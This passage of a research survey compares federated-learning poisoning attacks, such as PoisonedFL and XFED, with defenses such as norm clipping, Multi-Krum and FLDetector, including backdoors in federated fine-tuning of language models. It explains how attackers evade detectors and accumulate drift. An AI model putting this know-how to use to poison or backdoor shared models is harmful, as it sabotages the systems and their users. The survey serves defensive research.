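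A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that all pushes are equally large and that each weight's push reverses at random with the given probability. The 100 pushes of 0.1 then add up as follows:

| Flipping rate | Total movement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | about 3 |
| 35% | about 1.4 |
| 50% | about 1 |

By this estimate, MPAF's updates add up hardly better than updates in random directions. Their direction can change even though the target is fixed, probably because the pull on a weight reverses once it passes its target value.

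### PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues designed PoisonedFL to keep the flipping rate at zero. At the start, the attacker randomly chooses whether to push each weight up or down, and then never changes that choice. The attacker makes the pushes smaller when the shared model's recent changes suggest that the server is filtering out the malicious updates. A random direction is harmful enough because even an accurate model becomes useless if it moves far enough in a random direction.

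The default setup again had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. The reported 20% is the ratio of fake clients to genuine ones. The server drew 10% of all clients each round, so on average 24 of the 144 participants were fake. Training lasted 6,000 rounds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The norm bound in each round was the average length of the genuine updates, which is quite strict.

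The table gives the model's error rate under norm bounding, in percent. Random guessing would give an error rate of 90% on the three image datasets and 99% on Purchase.

| Dataset | No attack | Strongest of five attacks that could see all genuine updates | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 6.9 | 31.0 | 90.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.7 | 86.3 |
| Purchase | 8.3 | 20.8 | 26.0 | 70.7 |
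| CIFAR-10 | 35.0 | 62.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, PoisonedFL raised the error rate from 26% to 96%. The CIFAR-10 test is the least informative of these because the model was already weak without an attack and MPAF was enough to ruin it.

The attacker's updates did add up over time. On the Purchase dataset, every weight ended up above or below its starting value, as the attacker had chosen. The model ended at a distance of 339 from its starting point, compared with about 25 under older attacks that barely affected accuracy. When the server used clipping, enormous updates worked about as well as carefully sized ones, because clipping shortened them without changing their direction.

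The other defenses also failed in most cases. Multi-Krum's error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 35% to 90%, for example.

### How does this fit with the 5,000-round test?

In the long test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, a model protected by norm bounding lost less than five points of accuracy over 5,000 rounds with ε = 0.1%. The attacks included STAT-OPT, but none pushed in the same direction throughout, so the test may understate what a patient attacker could do.

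But the share of attackers also differed enormously. The displacement bound from earlier limits the attackers' expected total push to ηετT. With η = 1 and a constant τ, it gives these limits:

| Test | Attackers' share of all clients | Rounds | Largest expected total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, long test | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5τ |
| PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10, 1% fake clients | 1.0% | 10,000 | 99τ |
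| PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10, 5% fake clients | 4.8% | 10,000 | 476τ |
| PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10, 20% fake clients | 16.7% | 10,000 | 1,667τ |

Even if they had always pushed in the same direction, the attackers in the long test could have moved the model by only 5τ, which is how far it could move in five rounds if every client sent a full-length update in one direction. PoisonedFL's default attackers could move it over 300 times as far.

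Honest clients can also resist a small group of attackers much more easily. Suppose every update has length τ. To stop the drift, the honest updates must cancel the malicious ones. With 20 fake clients for every 100 honest ones, each honest client must direct a fifth of its update's length against the attack, compared with only a thousandth when there is one attacker per 1,000 clients. The further the model drifts, the more its errors cause honest updates to oppose the drift, so we expect a small group of attackers to move the model only a short distance.

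Both results can therefore be right. A fixed direction lets attackers use their whole allowance, but at 0.1% the allowance is very small. To reach a total push of 476τ, they would need 476,000 rounds, while the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives 500 to 10,000 rounds as typical for cross-device training. (PoisonedFL may not have needed the full 476τ to succeed, so the true number could be much lower.)

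Xie and colleagues varied the participation rate from 1% to 100% on Fashion-MNIST and saw almost no effect on any attack. This also fits the displacement bound, because the number of clients per round cancels out of it.

The outcome is uncertain when attackers control between 0.1% and 5% of clients. Xie and colleagues varied the number of fake clients from 1% to 20% of the genuine ones on CIFAR-10. At 5%, PoisonedFL broke every defense except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Evidence from 1% to 5% comes mainly from this one experiment, which used 1,200 genuine clients and a weak model. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm bounding at 1% and found that accuracy fell by less than a percentage point in most settings, but those runs lasted at most 1,000 rounds and used older attacks. Neither study tested an attacker with between 0.1% and 1% of clients who keeps pushing the model in one direction for thousands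 of rounds.

This gap matters most for smaller systems. In Gboard's smallest population of about 800,000 devices, an attacker would need 40,000 fake clients to reach 5%. Emulators might make that affordable, but each fake client would also have to pass Google's integrity check. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators keep fake clients out, so the reassuring claim depends on checks like this one as well as on clipping.

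### Attackers who don't coordinate

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, doubt that an attacker could get so many fake clients past such checks, or keep 200,000 hacked phones in contact with a control server without being noticed. Their attackers are real devices that are infected with malware and never communicate with one another. Each device computes an honest update from its own data and then shifts it in the opposite direction. It estimates a plausible size for the shift from how much the shared model changed in earlier rounds.

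By default, 20% of clients were malicious. Most tests used 40 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round, but one simulated 50,000 clients with 500 per round. Mouri and colleagues averaged accuracy over the last tenth of training, which avoids the best-round problem in the study by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

Tests of the XFED attack did not include plain norm bounding. The closest defense they included was clipped clustering, which clips updates and then groups them to filter out suspicious ones. XFED lowered accuracy under this defense by 63 points from 81% on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, and by 20 points from 84% on Fashion-MNIST with 40 clients. In MNIST tests that varied the share of attackers from 1% to 30%, 5% was enough to break clipped clustering and four other defenses.

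Plain norm bounding might do better. Suppose clients have similar data, 20% of them are malicious and push the model backward, and clipping makes all updates equally long. On average, the malicious updates then cancel only part of the honest ones, so the model still learns at about 60% of its normal speed. Attackers can reverse the model's direction only if their updates are more than four times as long as the honest ones, and a bound near the typical honest length prevents that. Nobody seems to have tested this experimentally.

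Mouri and colleagues also tested PoisonedFL and got very different results from Xie and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered accuracy by only 6 points against clipped clustering and 3 against Multi-Krum, but by 51 against the trimmed mean. One likely reason for the difference is that Mouri's test lasted 255 rounds rather than Xie's 10,000, which gave an attack that relies on accumulation little time to work.

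XFED removes the need for communication, but the attacker still has to infect a fifth of the clients. Mouri and colleagues cite Android malware such as Triada and Joker as precedents. Those cases show that malware can spread quietly, but not that it can reach 20% of a particular app's users.

### Defenses that use several rounds

The server could detect an attack that builds up over time by using information from many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues have each client send a running average of its recent gradients, called worker momentum. Averaging over about ten rounds cuts the variance of the noise in honest clients' gradients roughly tenfold, while a steady malicious push stays as large as before and so becomes easier to spot. They tested this with centered clipping on CIFAR-10, using 25 clients, usually including 5 attackers. Under the "Little Is Enough" attack, accuracy stayed very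 close to that of training without attackers.

Centered clipping measures updates from a reference point that the server sends to its clients. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack that uses this point to get past the defense. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also reports attacks that break centered clipping and FLDetector, a defense that scores clients over several rounds.

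FLDetector predicts each client's next update from past training and flags clients whose updates keep missing the prediction. In tests by Xie and colleagues, FLDetector kept the error rate on CIFAR-10 at 34% under the MPAF attack, but the error rate rose to 90% under PoisonedFL. FLDetector classified all of PoisonedFL's clients as honest because their updates are unusually consistent.

Xie and colleagues then tried the opposite approach and flagged clients whose updates kept the same signs from round to round. This caught the original attack but stopped working once the attackers randomly varied about 8% of the signs. A second detector looked for clients that sent nearly identical updates, but the attackers also evaded it by adding random variation. In both cases, the adapted attack still ruined the model.

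Attackers can also exploit a server's memory. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, consider malicious clients who behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) gives PoisonedFL and attackers who leave and reconnect as reasons defenses need memory. But a record tied to a client's identity is of little use if the attacker can return under a new identity. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if the set of malicious clients can change every round, rules with memory face the same error limit as rules without it.

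Detection across rounds therefore works better for hospitals and banks, which take part under a known name, than for phones. Secure aggregation may also hide each phone's updates.

Defenders can also try to repair the model afterwards. Returning to an earlier version works less well against slow poisoning than against a sudden collapse, because recent versions have drifted too, and the drift resumes if the same attackers remain. *FedRecover* (2022) proposes rebuilding a poisoned model from stored information about earlier rounds, and *FedUP* (2025) proposes removing the attackers' influence by pruning parts of the model. Both require identifying the attackers first, which PoisonedFL makes difficult.

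The server could also limit how far the model moves from its starting point over the whole of training. Xie and colleagues tested this on the Purchase dataset with the median as the aggregation rule. They rescaled the finished model's total change to a fixed length. This lowered the error rate, but it remained high because rescaling doesn't change the direction that the attacker chose.

They applied the limit only after training, though. If the server enforced it in every round, honest clients could keep correcting the model's direction while attackers had less room to shift it, so that version should be tested too. It probably wouldn't be a complete solution. Under MPAF with norm bounding, the Purchase model ended at a distance of only 3 from its starting point, much less than in normal training, and its error rate still tripled.

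## Do independent re-tests reach the same verdict?

Most of the experiments described so far come from researchers who were proposing an attack or a defense, or responding to someone who had. Two benchmarks from 2025 instead tested many attacks and defenses with the same code. In both, clipping helped against some attacks but was weak against most repeated backdoor attacks. However, the attackers in both benchmarks controlled at least 10% of the clients.

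### Fifteen attacks and seventeen defenses

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") tested every combination of 15 attacks and 17 defenses on two image datasets. It also varied the training method and whether clients had similar or different data (β = 0.5), for 2,040 settings in all. Eight attacks are meant to ruin the whole model, and the other seven target particular inputs, mostly through backdoors. The table shows averages over each group of attacks, in percent.

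| Defense | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| CRFL (clipping and noise on the whole model) | 68.9 | 51.4 | 76.0 | 63.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
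| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |

Against untargeted attacks, norm clipping ranked third of the 17 defenses on MNIST and seventh of the 16 that ran on CIFAR-10. The top defense on both datasets, FLTrust, needs clean training data on the server. Against targeted attacks, clipping was hardly better than no defense, while Multi-Krum was among the best. The benchmark didn't include weak differential privacy. The closest method it tested was CRFL, which clips the whole model instead of each update.

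These were very harsh tests for clipping. Every client took part in every round, and attackers appear to have made up 20% of clients in some of the main runs and 48% in others. If 24 of 50 clients send updates in the opposite direction to the honest ones, and all updates have the same length, the attackers cancel all but two of the 26 honest updates, so the model learns at 4% of its normal speed. Even Krum's proof only holds for fewer than 24 attackers among 50 clients. A separate test on MNIST had only 10% attackers, but it didn't include norm clipping.

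The paper also doesn't state the norm bound, which is a serious omission. In Sun and colleagues' digit experiments, a bound of 3 stopped the backdoor and a bound of 5 didn't, so a poor result could mean either that clipping failed or that the bound was too loose.

### Random sampling with 10% attackers

The BackFed benchmark by Dao and colleagues is closer to a cross-device system because the server samples clients at random. In its tests, clipping stopped single-round attacks but barely weakened a repeated pixel-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, clipping didn't help at all. The pixel pattern succeeded 66.9% of the time with clipping and 65.2% without it, and an edge-case backdoor succeeded 93.8% with clipping and 91.6% without it.

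Trimmed means did even worse. On CIFAR-10, the pixel pattern succeeded 82.6% of the time against a trimmed mean, compared with 58.2% with no defense. The server learning rate, which Dao and colleagues set to 0.1 for defenses that have one, may partly explain this. As noted earlier, a low rate slows a backdoor but makes it last longer. The backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack with plain averaging, 127 with clipping and 20 with the trimmed mean, as we'd expect if the trimmed mean ran at a higher rate.

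The strongest attack in the benchmark was IBA, which trains a small network to generate the trigger. It succeeded at least 98% of the time against clipping on both datasets. But its triggers already fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, which means much of this success didn't come from malicious updates. Three of the benchmark's four authors, Nguyen, Doan and Wong, also helped create IBA.

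Without an attack, clipping lowered accuracy on FEMNIST from 74.8% to 73.3%, while the trimmed mean lowered it to 70.8% and the median to 54.1%. With 30 clients per round, all the aggregation rules took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds a round, so computation time was no reason to choose one over another.

An earlier re-test, *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), reported better results for weak differential privacy. It used a bound of 3 and noise of 0.0025 against backdoors on specific inputs. In three tests, backdoor accuracy was 16%, 12% and 9%, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 82% and 94%.

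### Six pitfalls in 50 defense papers

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 50 papers had tested their defenses. The review isn't fully independent, because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr worked on both it and the 2021 study that found simple defenses sufficient. It identifies six pitfalls in those tests, and the last column of the table shows which side each one usually favors.

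| Pitfall | How common | Usually favors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets, above all MNIST | About 30% of papers use only MNIST | Defense |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% | Defense |
| Slow training algorithms | About 40% | Attacker |
| No test with many sampled devices | 76% | Attacker |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | Defense |
| No accuracy figures for individual clients | 96% | Defense |

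Khan and colleagues then re-tested three defenses, mostly with attackers making up 20% of clients. The trimmed mean lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST with very uneven data (β = 0.1), its accuracy was 59% under the STAT-OPT attack and 51% under the stronger DYN-OPT attack.

Researchers re-testing FLDetector designed an attack that keeps malicious updates close to the defense's predictions. With federated averaging, FLDetector missed every attacker on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST, and two thirds of attackers on CIFAR-10.

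The third defense, FedRecover, nearly restored a poisoned MNIST model, but it fell 11 points short on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. In one test with the same amount of communication, retraining from scratch with honest clients reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 76% for FedRecover.

None of these re-tests covers norm bounding. The most relevant experiment uses plain averaging on text from the programming forum Stack Overflow, with 342,477 users as clients and 50 of them taking part in each round. STAT-OPT did a lot of damage when 20% of clients were attackers but none when attackers were rare. The paper gives the threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another. At 2%, a round would contain one attacker on average.

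This fills a gap in the 2021 study, which had no text data, but it doesn't show that plain averaging is safe. STAT-OPT is a far milder attack than multiplying an update by 10²⁰. The server also used Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's change by the typical size of its recent changes. This limits how far one huge update can move the model, much as a norm bound would. A huge update could still stall training, because Adam would shrink the changes from honest clients that follow.

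### Do the studies on both sides avoid these pitfalls?

Sun and colleagues used only an easy digit dataset, and their attacker planned each round separately, but they had thousands of clients and data that differed naturally from writer to writer. Shejwalkar and colleagues avoided more of the pitfalls by using harder datasets, sampled clients and strong attacks, including the two that Khan and colleagues chose for their tests. The main weakness of Shejwalkar and colleagues' study is that it measures success by accuracy in the best round, which can hide a later collapse.

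Neither study reports accuracy for individual clients, and an average can hide a lot of harm. Khan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on data in which one class was ten times as common as each of the others. Under attack, the model's overall accuracy was 48%, but its per-class accuracy averaged 27%.

Attack papers have the opposite problems. Xie and colleagues gave PoisonedFL 6,000 rounds on MNIST, while Khan and colleagues reached 98% accuracy on that dataset in 50 rounds of federated averaging. The setups differ, but an operator who stops training once the model is accurate enough would give a slow attack much less time. An operator who keeps training on new data would not limit the attack this way.

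Small populations can also make an attacker look rarer than it is. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who each plant a separate backdoor. In one test, a single attacker among 100 clients took part in all 200 rounds, with ten clients per round. That attacker was 1% of the population but sent 10% of the updates. When the server combined updates by plain averaging, the attacker's backdoors reached average accuracies of 86% to 99% on four datasets.

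Another of their results shows why backdoor accuracy means little on its own. Eight attackers took turns sending boosted updates, and on Tiny ImageNet the last one's backdoor worked 99.3% of the time. But the model's ordinary accuracy was 0.5%, the same as guessing at random among 200 classes. A model that gives every image the last attacker's label would produce both figures.

Software bugs are another problem. Dao and colleagues found that most attack code adds the trigger after the image is rescaled for the network, although a real attacker can only alter the original image. The official code for A3FL, which did well against clipping in the *DOPA* experiments, allowed pixel values that no real image could have. Fixing this made the attack much weaker. Dao and colleagues also report that Neurotoxin's tests used the same backdoor data for training and evaluation. Neurotoxin and Chameleon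 were both less effective when malicious clients had different data instead of sharing one dataset.

### Which disagreements are real?

Raj and colleagues say that differences in data, attack settings and measures still make it hard to compare methods. The table lists the main designs. For Wang and colleagues, it includes only the tests with defenses. The attackers' share is their share of clients or, in tests where they followed a fixed schedule, their share of updates.

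| Study | Total clients | Clients per round | Attackers' share | Attack frequency | Data and model | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 3,383 | 30 | 0.33% or 3.3% | Every tenth round or every round | Digits; five-layer network | Backdoor accuracy over time |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 1,000 to 34,000 | 25 or 50 | 0.01% to 10% | When sampled | Characters, photos, purchases; classifiers | Loss of best-round accuracy |
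| Khan and colleagues, text test | 342,477 | 50 | Up to 20% | When sampled | Forum posts; small recurrent network | Loss of accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 to 3,383 | 10 or 30 | 0.33% to 1% | Every tenth round | Photos, digits, tweets; classifiers | Backdoor accuracy |
| Lycklama and colleagues | 100 or 3,383 | 40 or 30 | 2.5% or 3.3% | Every round | Photos, digits; classifiers | Backdoor accuracy over time |
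| Xie and colleagues | 1,440 | About 144 | 16.7% | When sampled | Images, purchases; classifiers | Error rate |
| *SoK* | 20 or 50 | All | 10% to 48% | Every round | MNIST, LeNet-5; CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Average accuracy and attack success |
| Dao and colleagues | 100 or 3,550 | 10 or 30 | 10% | When sampled | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18; FEMNIST, LeNet | Attack success in last 30 attack rounds |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the share of clients that attackers control. In the benchmarks, simple defenses often fail when that share is 10% or more, and Shejwalkar and colleagues also saw them start to fail at 10%. The reassuring claim depends on shares of 0.1% and 0.01%, which no benchmark tested, so the benchmark results neither confirm nor refute it.

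The attacker's aim explains another part of the disagreement. With about 1% of clients attacking, Wang and colleagues planted rare backdoors despite clipping, while Shejwalkar and colleagues found that clipping protected overall accuracy. Both results can be right, because a model can contain a backdoor and still lose almost no accuracy.

Some results still conflict, including those for pixel-pattern backdoors on handwriting. Clipping held these backdoors to 7% in the experiments of Naseri and colleagues, but not in those of Lycklama and colleagues or Dao and colleagues. Dao and colleagues had more attackers per round and used a 4 × 4 patch instead of a single pixel, which supports the earlier guess that larger patterns are easier to learn.

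The two benchmarks also gave different results for FLAME, which combines its grouping of updates with clipping and noise. In *SoK*, FLAME held targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 to an average success rate of 17.9%. In the tests by Dao and colleagues, a pixel-pattern backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time, and FLAME caught only about one malicious update in nine. Both benchmarks used the same dataset, the same type of network and β = 0.5. One possible reason for the difference is that FLAME had only ten updates per round to group in the second benchmark, but neither team tested this.

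In both benchmarks, Multi-Krum stopped ordinary backdoors on CIFAR-10 much better than clipping did. In the tests by Dao and colleagues, the pixel pattern succeeded 12.2% of the time against Multi-Krum and 48.9% against clipping. But they gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. Even with this information, it caught only 26% of the malicious updates on FEMNIST.

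### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to adapt a large language model to their data. To save computation, clients often leave the model's original weights W unchanged and train two small matrices, B and A, together called an adapter. The adapted model uses the weights W + BA.

*FedSecurity* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmarking of attacks and defenses to federated large language models. Neither of the 2025 benchmarks tested clipping on adapters, nor did Khan and colleagues. Dao and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model, to classify tweets. With 10% attackers using model replacement and no defense on the server, the backdoor still succeeded more than 95% of the time 200 rounds after the attack ended. The closest evidence on clipping is the GPT-2 experiment by Choe and colleagues, in which attackers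 sent 10% of the updates during the attack and backdoors lasted over 400 rounds despite a bound of 0.3.

The results for ordinary models may not carry over to adapters. If an attacker changes the two matrices by δB and δA, the model's effective weights change by

$$(B+\delta B)(A+\delta A)-BA = B\,\delta A+\delta B\,A+\delta B\,\delta A$$

The size of this change depends on B and A as well as on the attacker's update. Suppose each matrix is a single number and the attacker adds 0.1 to both. Their product rises by 0.11 if both start at 0.5, but by 0.51 if they start at 2 and 3. A fixed bound on adapter updates can therefore let an attacker change the model more as the adapter's values grow during training.
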